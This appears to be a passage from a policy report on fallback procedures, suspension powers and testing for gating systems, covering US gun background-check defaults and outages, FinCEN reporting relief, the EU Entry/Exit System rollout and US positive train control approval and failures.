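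The available figures suggest a decline, but they are hard to compare because they may not all measure the same thing. The Center for American Progress counts 4,240 late denials in 2018, and the FBI's figure for 2023 is 3,139. A senator who wants to end default sales cited 2,758 prohibited sales in 2024 but gave no source, according to Pew Pew Tactical, a gun-review site. The figure for 2025 is 2,232.

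### When the whole system is down

The three-day default is designed for a single slow check. It applies only after a dealer has started a check, so a dealer who could not reach NICS at all probably could not rely on it. The gate would then fail closed for everybody during an outage, although it fails open when a single check is slow. There appears to be no specific federal rule for such an outage, whereas European Union law lets border authorities suspend parts of the Entry/Exit System.

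In Washington State, a 2024 outage stopped gun background checks completely. The State Patrol checks buyers through its own system, which needs records from the state's courts, and a hack on November 2 took the court networks offline. KIRO 7's *Gun sales resume in Washington after system outage halted background checks statewide* reported that the State Patrol then received an average of 700 requests a day and could not process any of them. The agency had no manual fallback. Its spokesman, Chris Loftis, acknowledged that buyers had a right to their checks but told The Daily Herald that "the bridge is out." The system returned after several weeks.

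Alan Gottlieb, the founder of a gun-rights group that threatened to sue, said residents "have had their rights under the federal and state constitutions suspended", according to *Bellevue pro-gun rights group threatens lawsuit against WSP over halted background checks*. The argument that a missing answer should not block a sale is much stronger here, because the default meant to protect a buyer from a slow examiner did not help the thousands affected when the network failed. Giffords now lists time limits for unfinished checks in Washington, starting at ten days for a rifle or shotgun, yet local reports say purchases were held up for weeks. A tester should therefore find out whether the clock starts when a dealer first tries to submit a check or only when the system accepts it.

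Loftis told dealers that the backlog would "process through as normal" once the courts were back, as quoted in AmmoLand's *Washington Background Checks On Hold to System Disruption* (2024). At 700 requests a day, each week of the outage added about 4,900 checks to the backlog. The State Patrol usually handles between 400 and 1,000 checks a day. If 1,000 was its limit, it could process 300 backlogged checks a day on top of new requests, and needed about 16 days to clear each week of backlog.

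People can also stop checks deliberately because they no longer trust the records. In November 2026 the FBI was reportedly investigating a breach of NCIC, one of the three databases that NICS searches. Stevenson (2026), in *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach*, wrote on November 21 that the FBI had not publicly confirmed the breach and that nobody yet knew whether the intruders had changed any records. Two days later, Edwards (2026), in *Hackers Target FBI Database Used to Vet Gun Buyers*, reported that the hack had halted gun checks in Washington State.

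Tampering with records is harder to notice than an outage. If an intruder deletes a warrant from a database, NICS may quickly return a normal "proceed" response to the dealer. Testers could detect such deletions by planting records of fictitious prohibited buyers in each database and submitting checks on them every day. If one of these buyers passed, the FBI would know that records had disappeared.

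The default also weakens any stop control on NICS. If the FBI halted the system on a Monday because it suspected tampering, dealers might be unable to start new checks. But the three-business-day clock on delayed checks would keep running, and many of those buyers could collect their guns by the end of the week. To block those sales, the FBI would have to issue denials it could not justify. A stop test for NICS should therefore confirm that new answers cease and also follow delayed cases past the third business day.

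### Forgiving late reports from banks

The same month, US agencies had to decide what to do when another system could not receive legally required reports. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, took systems offline after an intrusion. Its main filing portal kept working, according to *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* (Otto, 2026). Banks that used another channel, Secure Data Transfer Mode, could not file normally.

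FinCEN granted these banks relief on November 24. The next day, four banking regulators, including the Federal Reserve, promised not to cite or penalize them for reports affected by the disruption. Newsroom America's *US Bank Regulators Pledge No Enforcement Over BSA Reporting Failures* (2026) notes that the relief covered only institutions already using the channel on November 18, so a bank could not switch to it afterwards to gain time. The regulators also agreed in advance to follow any changes FinCEN made to its terms.

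Banks use the FinCEN system to file reports that tell investigators about transactions. The system is not a gate, because FinCEN does not approve or block a transaction by receiving a report. The agencies could therefore postpone the filing duty without allowing anything they would otherwise have prevented. Filers have until December 30 (Constantin, 2026, *FinCEN hack*), and a report that arrives then still contains the same information. Investigators lose time, which may matter in a live case, but a late report is usually much more useful than a gun check that finishes after the buyer has used the gun.

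The relief was also an exception that officials wrote for one disruption, with named beneficiaries and an end date. The gun default applies automatically, however many checks are late and whatever the reason. Writing an exception during a crisis takes time, in this case six days from the cutoff date. Because the banks share a deadline, many may send six weeks of reports in the last few days of December, a risk familiar from Google's restart. FinCEN could test the restored channel with that volume beforehand, or give groups of banks different dates.

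## The European Union's Entry/Exit System, 2025–2026

Unlike the US gun-check law, EU law set out in advance when officials could suspend a new border database, the Entry/Exit System (EES). European countries introduced the EES in steps between October 12, 2025 and April 10, 2026. During that period, border guards kept stamping passports, and any participating country could suspend the EES at a crossing point if the system broke down or queues became too long.

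The EES covers short-stay visitors from outside the EU to the Schengen area, a group of 29 European countries that have mostly abolished border checks among themselves. These visitors may stay at most 90 days in any 180-day period. Before the EES, border guards had to count the days from the stamps in each passport.

### What the system automates

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2226* (2017) sets out what the EES records. At a visitor's first crossing, guards create a file with the person's name, passport details and a live facial image. They add four fingerprints if the visitor does not need a visa and is at least 12 years old. Visa holders' fingerprints are already in a separate visa database. Each later crossing adds a date, time and place to the file, and guards also record refusals of entry.

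When the visitor returns, the software compares the live face with the stored image. If they don't match, it compares fingerprints, and if that fails too, guards can search the whole database for the person. A calculator works out how many days the visitor has left, and another function lists people who have no exit record when their permitted stay ends. The calculator does ordinary arithmetic, whereas modern face matching generally relies on machine learning.

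The guard still decides whether to admit the visitor, partly by judging whether the reason for the trip is believable. The law also allows e-gates, which can register a crossing automatically. Airlines can ask the system whether a passenger has already used up a visa, but the "OK" or "NOT OK" they receive does not count as a decision on entry.

A fault in the EES can therefore delay everybody in the queue, which people notice at once. It can also leave a wrong or missing record, which a lawful visitor may discover only months later, when a guard in another country sees an apparent overstay.

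### A rollout in 180 days

The 2017 law required every country to start using the whole system at every crossing point on the same day. Before then, eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the central database, had to complete a comprehensive test with the participating countries, and each country had to confirm that it was ready. By the summer of 2025, some countries had still not confirmed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534* (2025) gives this as one reason for a gradual start. It also says that a simultaneous start would put the system and the flow of passengers at risk.

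Article 3 of the new regulation covers planning. By August 25, 2025, eu-LISA had to give the EU institutions and the participating countries a plan that set targets for the central system's performance and availability, explained how defects from minor to "blocking" would be handled, and included contingency procedures. Each country then had until September 24, 18 days before the launch, to submit its own plan. From the 30th day of operation, countries also had to send monthly reports on any departures from their plans and how they were correcting them.

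Article 4 sets the minimum share of crossings that each country had to register:

| Deadline | Share of crossings | Use of faces and fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| November 10, 2025 | 10% | Optional for the first 60 days |
| January 9, 2026 | 35% | At half of all crossing points or more |
| March 10, 2026 | 50% | At all crossing points |
| March 30, 2026 | 100% | At all crossing points |

Countries had two months to raise registration from 10% to 35% of crossings, but only 20 days for the last step, from half to all. A country that kept exactly to these deadlines had 11 days of experience with full registration before the rollout rules ended on April 9.

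Countries could begin using the EES at a few crossing points, or even in a few lanes. This was a sensible way to limit the damage from early faults, but it also let them leave the busiest lanes until late. A country could therefore register 35% of its crossings without having tried the EES at its largest airport during peak hours.

### Two records of every crossing

Under Article 5, guards had to stamp passports on every entry and exit throughout the rollout. They also had to disregard the calculator and the list of overstayers, because the database contained only some crossings. Suppose a visitor entered on December 1 at an airport that used the EES and left a week later through a port that did not. By the end of February, the calculator would count that visitor as having used all 90 days.

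Any results from the calculator therefore had no effect, as in shadow mode. But the trial was poor preparation for using it, because missing data would have produced so many wrong answers that a software error could easily have gone unnoticed. eu-LISA (2026) published no figures on overstayers in its report on the first quarter of 2026, because the calculator's information was unreliable. Border authorities could start relying on these functions on April 10 without having tried them on complete data.

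Article 5 also says which record prevails if the passport and the database disagree:

| Situation during the rollout | Record that prevails |
|---|---|
| The EES has no relevant data | The stamp |
| The passport has no stamp | The EES |
| The stamp conflicts with a file that contains biometric data | The EES |
| The stamp conflicts with a file without biometric data | Officials decide case by case |
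| The EES shows no exit after a permitted stay ended | Officials decide case by case |

Files that include a face image or fingerprint are more trustworthy because they give good evidence of who crossed the border. They may still be incomplete, so the regulation prohibited officials from acting against anyone solely because the EES lacked a record of an entry or exit.

Daily stamping kept guards in practice with the manual method and gave visitors their own proof of when they had arrived and left. It also created an independent record that officials could have used to test the EES. They could have taken a random sample of passports from crossing points that used the system and compared every stamp with the database. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 stamps without a discrepancy would have shown an error rate below one in 1,000. The regulation did not require this comparison, and eu-LISA's report contains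 no results from one.

During the rollout, guards had to both stamp each visitor's passport and record the visitor in the EES. Processing times from that period therefore overstate the burden of the EES alone, although queues continued after the stamping stopped.

### What the end of stamping removed

Wahl (2026) notes in *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* that guards have not had to stamp passports routinely since April 10. For 180 days after that date, they still had to check old stamps because some recent stays were recorded only in passports.

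Stamps also remain the last resort in the permanent fallback procedure, set out in Article 21 of the 2017 regulation. If the central database is down, guards store the data in the national interface, the equipment that connects each country to the database. If that is impossible, they use local computers. If this also fails, they write down the details by hand, without biometrics, and stamp the passport. These records must be entered later, and guards collect the missing biometrics at the visitor's next crossing.

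This fallback is well designed in principle, but the 2025 regulation suspended Article 21 for the whole rollout. Countries did not have to use it while passport stamps provided a second record. They therefore spent six months practising a different fallback from the one they have depended on since. Guards will also become slower at a method they rarely use. That slowness can matter a lot, as it did in 2023, when NATS staff could enter only a few flight plans an hour by hand.

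A test of Article 21 would disconnect a busy crossing point from the central database, then from the national interface and finally from local storage, while visitors kept arriving. It would also have to include entering the paper records afterwards. If guards recorded 5,000 crossings on paper and each took two minutes to enter, the backlog would take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. Other countries would see incomplete records for those visitors until staff finished.

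### Who could suspend the system

Article 7 of the 2025 regulation gave the participating countries the stop control. An airport or airline could ask for a suspension but not order one. The power to suspend became much narrower when the rollout ended.

| | During the rollout | From April 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A serious technical failure, or excessive waits in exceptional circumstances | Excessive waits in exceptional circumstances |
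| Type | Full or partial | Partial only |
| Time limit | As short as possible, with no fixed maximum | Six hours at a crossing point |
| Expiry of the power | April 9, 2026 | 90 days later, or 150 if too few files had biometric data |

In a partial suspension, guards stop collecting faces and fingerprints but still record the visitor's identity, passport and crossing. In a full suspension, they record nothing in the EES. In both cases, they continue to check passports, visas and the other conditions for entry. During the rollout, they also continued stamping passports, and if the EES was suspended, they consulted the visa database directly.

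Countries had six hours from the start of a suspension to tell the Commission and eu-LISA why they had suspended the system and for how long. After suspensions were also limited to six hours, the notice could arrive just as the suspension ended. That is acceptable for a stop control, which should not have to wait for the Commission's permission, but the notices are useful mainly for later analysis.

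The regulation does not define an "excessive" wait, so one country might suspend biometrics after 45 minutes and another after three hours. It also did not require a drill, which could have revealed some of the likely problems. For example, a shift supervisor may not know who can authorize a suspension at 6 a.m. on a Sunday, or the kiosks may keep prompting travellers for fingerprints after the guards have stopped taking them. A country could have checked for such problems by suspending biometrics at each large airport once during a quiet hour and timing how long the change took to reach every booth and kiosk.

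### Registrations and refusals

In late December 2025 the Commission reported 13.3 million entries and exits in the EES, 60% of them with biometric data, according to European Newsroom. The total had passed 52 million by the time the system was fully in operation in April, the Commission announced in EU Reporter's *Entry/Exit System* (2026). By July the total had reached about 110 million. The system recorded an average of fewer than 200,000 crossings a day in its first two and a half months and more than 500,000 a day between April and July.

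The Commission also presents refusals of entry as evidence of success. The Connexion's *EES* reports that the Commission told Politico the EES had prevented 43,728 people from entering the Schengen area since October. But guards also refused people before the EES existed, and the total does not show how many of these people they would have refused without it, or how many refusals were mistakes.

eu-LISA counted 19,985 refusals of entry between January and March 2026. Of these, 7,202 concerned visitors who could not justify the purpose or conditions of their stay, which is largely a guard's judgment. Another 4,353 concerned visitors who had already used up their permitted days. Guards had to disregard the calculator at the time, so they presumably worked this out from stamps or individual records. Only 200 refusals were for false passports, visas or similar documents, and 17 were for refusing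 to give biometric data.

The roughly 100 cases of identity fraud that the Commission had reported by December are better evidence for the biometric checks, because a passport stamp cannot show that one person is using two names. But nobody has published how many impostors the system missed or how many genuine travellers it failed to recognize. If the face match wrongly failed for one visitor in 100, about 5,000 of the 500,000 people crossing each day would need a second check. This would hardly affect the refusal figures, but it could noticeably lengthen the queues.

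### Seventy seconds and three-hour queues

The industry's complaints began at the first stage. Olivier Jankovec, head of the airports' association ACI EUROPE, said there was already "significant discomfort" with registration at only 10%, and predicted much worse congestion at 35%, Travel Tomorrow reported. ACI EUROPE's *Review of Schengen Entry-Exit System urgently needed to avoid systemic disruptions* (2025) reported that processing times had risen by up to 70% and that waits had reached three hours.

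The next stage began on January 9 as planned. In February the airline association IATA (2026), together with ACI EUROPE and Airlines for Europe (A4E), reported waits of up to two hours and warned of four hours or more in the summer. The longest reported wait had fallen since December, despite Jankovec's prediction, but the problem was not necessarily shrinking, because far fewer people usually travel in January and February than at Christmas.

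On April 10, the first day of full operation, the Commission said that registering a traveller took an average of 70 seconds when the system worked at full capacity. The same day, A4E's *Entry Exit System disruptions on first day of full operations* (2026) described delays and missed flights. Corry (2026), in *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire*, later reported that processing time per passenger had increased from 20 to 90 seconds.

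The Commission gave an average for a system in good working order, while the industry mostly published the worst waits it had seen. ACI EUROPE's 70% increase would lengthen a 20-second check to 34 seconds, not 90. The difference may be due to the date, since most travellers did not yet have to register in December. A first registration also takes more work than a later check, so average times should fall as more visitors return.

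Even if 70 seconds is correct, it is compatible with very long queues. Suppose 400 visitors an hour arrive for three hours at an airport with six staffed booths:

| Time per visitor | Visitors handled per hour | Queue after three hours | Wait for the last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,080 | None | Almost none |
| 70 seconds | 309 | 274 | 53 minutes |
| 90 seconds | 240 | 480 | Two hours |

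Increasing the time per check from 70 to 90 seconds makes each check 29% longer but more than doubles the wait. Small delays can lengthen waits this much whenever people arrive faster than the booths can process them. At 90 seconds per visitor, this airport would need ten booths to keep up.

The example also shows why airports valued partial suspension. If skipping biometrics reduced each check to 30 seconds, the six booths could handle 720 people an hour and clear a queue of 480 in 90 minutes, even with another 400 arriving every hour. The six-hour limit would be more than enough for one busy morning, but it might not cover a whole Saturday in August.

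### What caused the queues

The Commission considers the problem local. EMN Belgium's *European Commission rejects calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System* reports that about 20 of some 1,500 crossing points had operational difficulties in the summer, and that the Commission offered the countries concerned more support. Those 20 are just over 1% of crossing points, but they could handle a much larger share of travellers if they include major airports.

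Airports and airlines blame local problems too. CAPA's *ACI EUROPE and A4E call for 'immediate' EES operational changes* reports that Ryanair complained of broken kiosks and too few staff, and that IATA called for reliable equipment and a working pre-registration app. But the industry also faults the process itself. In October, ACI EUROPE and A4E asked for an end to "double verification" of the same traveller and to duplicate files, problems no single airport can fix.

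Both explanations have some support. On September 7, Corry reported waits of 150 minutes in Prague and 41 minutes in Paris. Both cities use the same central database under the same law, so staffing, equipment or the number of arrivals must account for much of the difference. But an unnecessary second check would lengthen the queue in both places and would do the most harm where staff were already short.

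To settle the dispute, countries could publish hourly figures for arrivals, booths in use, time per visitor and the longest wait at each large crossing point. If checks took equally long everywhere, the shared process would be the likely cause, but if they took 40 seconds at one airport and 90 at another with similar passengers, local equipment or training would be more likely. The Commission's 70-second average is consistent with either explanation.

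### The Commission's refusal and the end of the flexibility

In February, the airline industry asked for countries to be able to suspend the system, fully or partially, until the end of October 2026, as reported in Agence Europe's *European airline industry to call for at least a partial suspension*. It repeated its appeal for more flexibility at the start of the summer, and the Port of Dover also wanted a temporary suspension because of technical problems. The Commission refused in July, arguing that suspending the EES, even at individual crossing points, could affect the calculation of how long visitors had stayed.

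If 20,000 visitors left through an airport on a day when it recorded nothing, the database would still show them as present, and many would eventually appear to be overstayers. This is a strong argument against a full suspension without stamps. During the rollout, passport stamps would have proved that these visitors had left, so the EU made it much riskier to switch the system off when it ended routine stamping.

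The argument is weaker against a partial suspension, in which guards still record each entry and exit. The main loss is certainty about who crossed. Someone with two passports could enter on one and leave on the other, and without a fingerprint or facial image the database might not connect the two crossings. This gap is brief and affects few travellers, and the law already allowed it for up to six hours at a time.

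The power to suspend biometrics because of queues lasted until September 6, 60 days beyond its original expiry date of July 8. Under the regulation, this extension applied automatically if fewer than 80% of the files created during the rollout contained biometric data, so the later date implies that countries fell short of 80%. This may be partly because the law let them omit biometrics for the first 60 days.

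The flexibility expired even though Ryanair wanted it to continue until at least April 2027 and IATA warned against ending it. Practice may have been looser than the law, however. Pasola wrote in *Entry/Exit System update*, for the consumer group Which?, that airports were no longer "officially" allowed to pause the checks. Rowland (2026) noted in *EES border checks tighten (in theory) today* that Dover had not yet begun the biometric checks required for ferry passengers.

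Informal leeway can relieve a dangerous queue, but it is a poor substitute for a legal stop control. Guards cannot be sure they may use it, and a country that pauses checks unofficially has little reason to report the pause. The Commission would then see full compliance where the system regularly could not cope.

On October 12, ACI EUROPE and A4E asked the EU to restore partial suspension permanently. *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says* (Cudahy, 2026) reported that the travel sector was still calling the waits "unacceptable" by early December. A permanent power to suspend seems reasonable if it has a fixed trigger, such as a measured wait of 60 minutes, and a public record of every use. Use every weekend would then be evidence that an airport needed more booths or a faster process.

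### Judging the rollout as a supervised trial

The rollout had many features of a good supervised trial. Guards could overrule the system, the old method continued alongside it, and each country could stop it locally. The rollout also had four numerical targets, but these measured how much countries used the EES rather than how well it worked. A country could meet all four while its visitors waited three hours. The 2017 regulation defines three biometric error rates, including the share of registered people whom a search fails to find, but the 2025 targets include none of them.

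eu-LISA's plan, with its performance targets and categories of defects, was probably the closest thing to pass criteria. But the regulation does not make any stage conditional on meeting them. Under its explicit terms, a suspension did not change the timetable, so even repeated failures would not have delayed the next stage. US regulators, by comparison, required a supervised demonstration of automatic train controls before approving them.

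Only one rule in the timetable depended on a measured result, the test of whether 80% of files contained biometric data. Missing that mark gave countries 60 more days in which they could skip biometrics for up to six hours at a time, without postponing full operation. This was a sensible precaution, but the test did not measure queues. If 85% of files had contained biometric data, the power to skip biometrics would have expired in early July, however long people were waiting.

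There is a good case for fixed dates. The EU adopted the EES in 2017, and some countries were still not ready eight years later. If each step had required every country to pass a test, one slow country could have held up the other 28. Its missing records would also have kept the calculator unreliable for everybody, because visitors can enter through one country and leave through another.

A compromise would have been to keep the dates but withdraw the safeguards only when the evidence supported it. All countries would have moved to full registration on March 30, but each crossing point would have kept stamping and the power of full suspension until it had gone, say, 30 days without a wait of more than an hour. Well-prepared airports would have met that condition in the spring, while the others kept their fallback. The database would still have received records of nearly all crossings.

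The timetable also kept summer traffic out of the trial, which began after one summer and ended before the next. The Christmas rush came when countries had to register only 10% of crossings, and full operation began during the Easter holidays, a peak that A4E's *Disruption risks mounting with full Schengen Entry-Exit System rollout* (2026) had warned about 11 days earlier. If a country has 600,000 relevant crossings in March and 1.8 million in August, registering half of the March crossings means 300,000 registrations, a sixth of the number required in August.

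There appears to be no published evidence that anyone tested the EES at summer peak traffic before the summer. The 2017 regulation required a "comprehensive test" before the launch but did not specify how much traffic the test should include. A simulated load on the central database would not have reproduced the effects of tired families, broken kiosks and unstaffed booths. Several large airports could have rehearsed for the summer in March by sending every passenger from a few full flights through the EES at once, with only as many guards as they expected to have in August.

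The first overall evaluation is due in October 2028, three years after the launch and after three summers of operation. The Commission must assess, among other things, whether the EES has had a disproportionate effect on the flow of traffic at the borders.

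## Positive train control: a supervised demonstration before approval

US railroads had to show positive train control (PTC) working on trains in ordinary service before the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the rail safety regulator, would certify it, whereas the EU's border rollout advanced on fixed dates. PTC brakes a train automatically when the driver is about to break certain safety rules. It uses ordinary coded rules, not AI. PTC covers nearly 59,000 route miles, mostly main lines with regular passenger trains or heavy freight traffic that includes toxic gases, according to the FRA's proposed rule *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024).

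By law, PTC must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, unauthorized entry into work zones, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position. A computer on the locomotive holds a map of the line with its signals, switches and speed limits. It works out where the train is, in many systems by GPS. A central server called the back office sends it the limits within which the train may move, and trackside equipment reports the state of signals and switches.

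The computer then compares the distance to the next limit with the distance the train needs to stop. If a train slows at a steady rate a, its stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2a). A heavy train that slows by half a foot per second each second needs almost 1.5 miles to stop from 60 mph, but only about 0.65 miles from 40 mph. As the train nears the point where it must start braking, PTC warns the driver and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. A real braking calculation must also account for slopes and the train's weight.

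PTC is a gate because it blocks train movements that the rules do not permit. The Federal Railroad Administration (2022) describes two cases in which this gate fails closed. PTC must stop a train before a work zone unless the train has permission to enter. On a line with signals, it must also slow the train if it cannot determine which way a main-line switch is set.

### Four stages of approval

The Federal Railroad Administration's *PTC Testing* (2018), a set of slides for an industry meeting marked as for discussion only, describes how a railroad gets a system approved under Part 236, Subpart I of the federal rail regulations. The railroad first submits an implementation plan and a description of the technology. It then goes through these stages:

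| Stage | What the railroad must show | FRA's role |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Each subsystem works alone and with the others, and every track map is free of errors | None, except that the railroad must tell it about the map checks |
| Field tests | Equipment matches the maps, trains stop in time, and the complete system works in realistic scenarios | Approves the request and test plan, sets conditions, and may watch and audit |
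| Demonstration in ordinary service | The system works under a normal load with ordinary crews | Approves the request and receives immediate reports of critical anomalies |
| Safety plan and certification | The evidence supports the railroad's case that the system is safe | Decides whether to certify, sometimes with conditions |

To request a field test, a railroad must describe its procedures and safety precautions, say when and where it will test, and explain how the test may affect existing operations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Field testing requirements*, FRA may add any conditions it thinks train safety may require. FRA typically wants the detailed test plan ten days in advance and must approve it in writing before testing begins. Where a test train might pass a signal or overrun its limits, the railroad must keep all other traffic out of that section of track, an arrangement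 called an absolute block.

Most stages have a standard that the railroad must meet to finish. Every critical feature on the map, such as a switch or speed restriction, must match the real track. Engineers must normally fix and retest serious software faults before moving on, although FRA can agree to defer some of them. The most serious category covers faults that could cause death or disable an essential function and have no acceptable workaround. For these faults, the system must go offline until engineers have repaired and retested it.

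The final test stage, revenue service demonstration, uses trains that carry paying passengers or freight. Before it starts, the railroad must have trained enough staff, finished the relevant field tests and dealt with known hazards. The demonstration tests people as well as equipment, since a dispatcher who sends permission too late can cause trouble even if the software works.

During the demonstration, the railroad must immediately tell FRA's test monitor about any critical anomaly. These anomalies include failing to brake when PTC should have stopped or slowed the train, and braking without warning or need. FRA therefore watches for both wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked movements.

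### What the tests provoke on purpose

Field brake tests deliberately trigger enforced braking. PTC must stop a test train on rising, falling and level track a prescribed number of times without an overrun. The slides do not give the number, but it matters a lot because, by the 3/n rule, 30 stops without an overrun would still be compatible with an overrun rate of one in ten.

FRA's typical conditions forbid such braking tests on trains in revenue service. This is sensible because sudden braking could injure passengers, but it means that enforced braking occurs during the demonstration only if a driver makes a real mistake or PTC brakes in error. A month of careful driving might produce plenty of evidence about needless braking and almost none about whether PTC stops a train that is about to overrun.

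FRA's outline of the laboratory and field stages does not list a separate test for lost communications or a restart, so whether these are tested depends on the scenarios each railroad writes. A good test would cut the radio link just after the dispatcher had shortened a train's permission to move, and check that the train did not continue to the old limit. Testers could then restart the back office while many trains were waiting, and check that the server could handle them all at once and that each train received its current instructions.

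PTC also has a stop control, called a "cut out". The definition reproduced by CustomsMobile covers any disabling of the system during a trip, whether by the system itself or by a person with authorization. Testers should check that the driver can still brake normally after a cut out. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required train controls built into a locomotive's electronics to have a manual override that could bring the locomotive to a safe stop if electronic control failed.

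### Failing before departure and on the way

A train is generally not allowed to leave if its PTC will not start. If PTC fails after departure, the train may continue at a reduced speed. This distinction makes sense because a train waiting at a station endangers nobody, whereas one stopped on a main line blocks other trains and may strand passengers far from a platform.

The maximum speed after a failure on the way depends on the cargo and on which older protections still work. Block signals beside the track show whether the next section is clear. Cab signals show this inside the locomotive, and some work with an older form of automatic train control. The eCFR's *PTC system use and failures*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, sets these limits:

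| Protection still working | Passenger trains | Freight with toxic gases | Other freight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cab signals with automatic train control | 79 mph | 79 mph | 79 mph |
| Block signals | 59 mph | 40 mph | 49 mph |
| No block signals | 40 mph | 30 mph | 40 mph |

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a train at 59 mph needs about 44% less track to stop than one at 79 mph. If PTC is the only means of sending the crew mandatory instructions, the train must slow to restricted speed until the railroad has cleared the track ahead. Restricted speed is at most 20 mph, and slow enough for the train to stop within half the distance the driver can see.

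The railroad must find the cause and repair it "without undue delay", but the regulation sets no deadline in hours. If the fault is on the locomotive, the train may go no farther than the next designated repair location ahead. An inspector can check that limit much more easily than whether a delay was "undue".

The rules were more lenient at first. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) reminded railroads that Congress had expected some failures after the final deadline of December 31, 2020. For the next two years, a train could leave without working PTC if it followed the speed limits. Failures continued after that exception expired at the end of 2022.

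In its 2024 proposal, FRA acknowledged that the stricter rule could strand passengers and halt important freight. It proposed a new exception for faults that stop PTC from starting on several trains, such as a back-office failure. For the first 24 hours, trains could leave under the limits in the table. After that, they would have to travel at restricted speed. A 40-mile commuter journey that takes 40 minutes at a steady 60 mph would then take at least two hours.

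This is a well-designed degraded mode, because it gives a railroad time to get people home but makes a long outage very inconvenient. Unions worried that railroads would use the flexibility to delay repairs. One commuter railroad replied that it had little reason to delay them, because even a single slow train can disrupt its whole timetable. FRA also kept the power to refuse the exception if failures recurred. Two railroads said their recent outages had lasted about two hours, which suggests that 24 hours would usually be more than enough.

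The proposal would let an empty passenger train travel to a repair shop at up to 49 mph if there are no other trains on the track ahead and no workers along the route. Without this exception, the railroad has to send a working locomotive to move the train, which FRA estimated costs about $3,500 each time. The proposal would not otherwise help an individual train with a fault of its own.

As of July 8, 2026, the eCFR still contained the expired exceptions, and the new ones had not replaced them.

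### Turning PTC off with permission

Until the proposal takes effect, a railroad generally needs approval from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to keep running trains while its whole positive train control (PTC) system is off. On December 5, 2025, the back-office servers of two Florida railroads, Brightline and Florida East Coast Railway, failed. FRA's *Brightline Trains Florida’s and Florida East Coast Railway’s Requests to Operate* (2025) reports that both companies applied that day and received permission to run without PTC through December 8, subject to speed limits and other restrictions.

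FRA normally invites public comments before deciding and has 45 days to decide. In this case it acted quickly, and it accepted comments until December 19, 11 days after the permission had expired. FRA might not be as easy to reach at 3 a.m. on a public holiday, so a drill should include obtaining the approval as well as restarting the servers.

Railroads also turn PTC off for planned work. The Federal Railroad Administration said in a 2023 notice that during outages for upgrades, trains must follow the speed limits that usually apply when PTC fails. According to PolicyRisk's *Amtrak Wants to Tweak Its Train Safety Tech* (2025), Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, asked in October 2025 for quarterly outages through December 2030 to make its back office more reliable. PolicyRisk's *Long Island Rail Road Seeks PTC System Amendments* (2026) describes a May 2026 request to turn PTC off on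 about four miles of track in Queens, New York, during changes to a junction.

Under the 2024 proposal, a railroad would have to show that each planned outage was as short as possible and came at the least risky time. It would also have to explain how it would prevent each of the four kinds of accident during the outage. Some railroads instead do the work when no trains are running, which FRA prefers.

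FRA found no accidents associated with approved outages from 2022 to early 2024, but this is limited evidence that such outages are safe. FRA expects about 15 requests a year, and its estimates imply that roughly 5,200 trains would run during those outages. Even if that many had run without an accident, the 3/n rule would exclude only accident rates above about one in 1,700 trains, and a railroad with that rate would be extremely dangerous.

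### What the failure reports show

FRA keeps collecting evidence after certification. Each quarter, railroads report how often PTC failed to start, was cut out or malfunctioned. They also identify where each failure arose, such as the locomotive, the trackside equipment or the back office, and describe what they are doing about it. The Federal Register's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024) explains that FRA uses this information to direct inspections to places where failures are frequent or increasing. In July 2025 FRA removed a twice-yearly reporting requirement, but FRA's *Repealing a Redundant Reporting Requirement* (2025) states that the requirement only duplicated the quarterly report, which continues.

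FRA reported that PTC failed to start on approximately 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains in 2023. Using FRA's assumed average of 200 passengers per train, the passenger train failures affected about 47,000 people. One year's figures cannot show a trend, and calculating a failure rate would require the number of attempted starts. The 1,130 failures would be about one in 885 if railroads had made a million attempts, but about one in 88 if they had made 100,000.

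Cut outs are harder to interpret because the definition combines automatic failures with decisions by people. If cut outs became more common, the equipment might be getting worse, or crews might be asking to turn it off more often. Malfunctions that leave PTC running are a separate problem, since a train may set off normally with an unnoticed fault. FRA should publish all three rates each year, broken down by cause, so that outsiders can see whether the systems are improving.

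FRA also knew of eight system-wide outages in 2023 that stopped PTC from starting on multiple trains. It learned of these from voluntary reports, so the real number may be higher. Some PTC failures have begun in other systems, such as a dispatching system or electronic storage. The outages suggest that approval testing did not cover shared dependencies well enough. A demonstration on one line may succeed while using only a small part of the capacity of a server that later supports the whole network.

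Approval tests also seem to have missed a fault in the connection between PTC and the brakes. Safety+Health reported an FRA warning that a design problem there could allow PTC to be disabled. Field tests cover this connection for each class of locomotive, but checking that the brakes work when PTC is on would not necessarily reveal a way to turn it off, so testers also need to try to disable it.

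Railroads also change their systems after certification. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2021) revised the rules for such changes, and in its testing slides FRA calls for tests that confirm older functions still work. The check lost from Britain's flight-plan software shows why such tests are necessary.

Failure counts can miss confusing displays or poor training, so FRA and NASA have also interviewed rail workers who reported close calls. The interviews included up to 45 questions on subjects such as PTC faults, training and how people work with the system.

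### When crews rely on a limited mode

Users can also expect too much of a PTC system that is working as designed. In "Restricted Mode", many systems enforce only the upper limit of restricted speed. PTC does not detect standing trains or misaligned switches in this mode, so the crew must choose a speed that lets them stop in time.

Suppose a driver can see 600 feet of clear track. The train must be able to stop within half that distance, 300 feet. If braking slows it by half a foot per second every second, it can go no faster than about 12 mph. At 20 mph it would need 860 feet to stop, so even if the driver braked immediately, it would hit a train standing 600 feet away at about 11 mph. PTC would have allowed this because the train never exceeded 20 mph.

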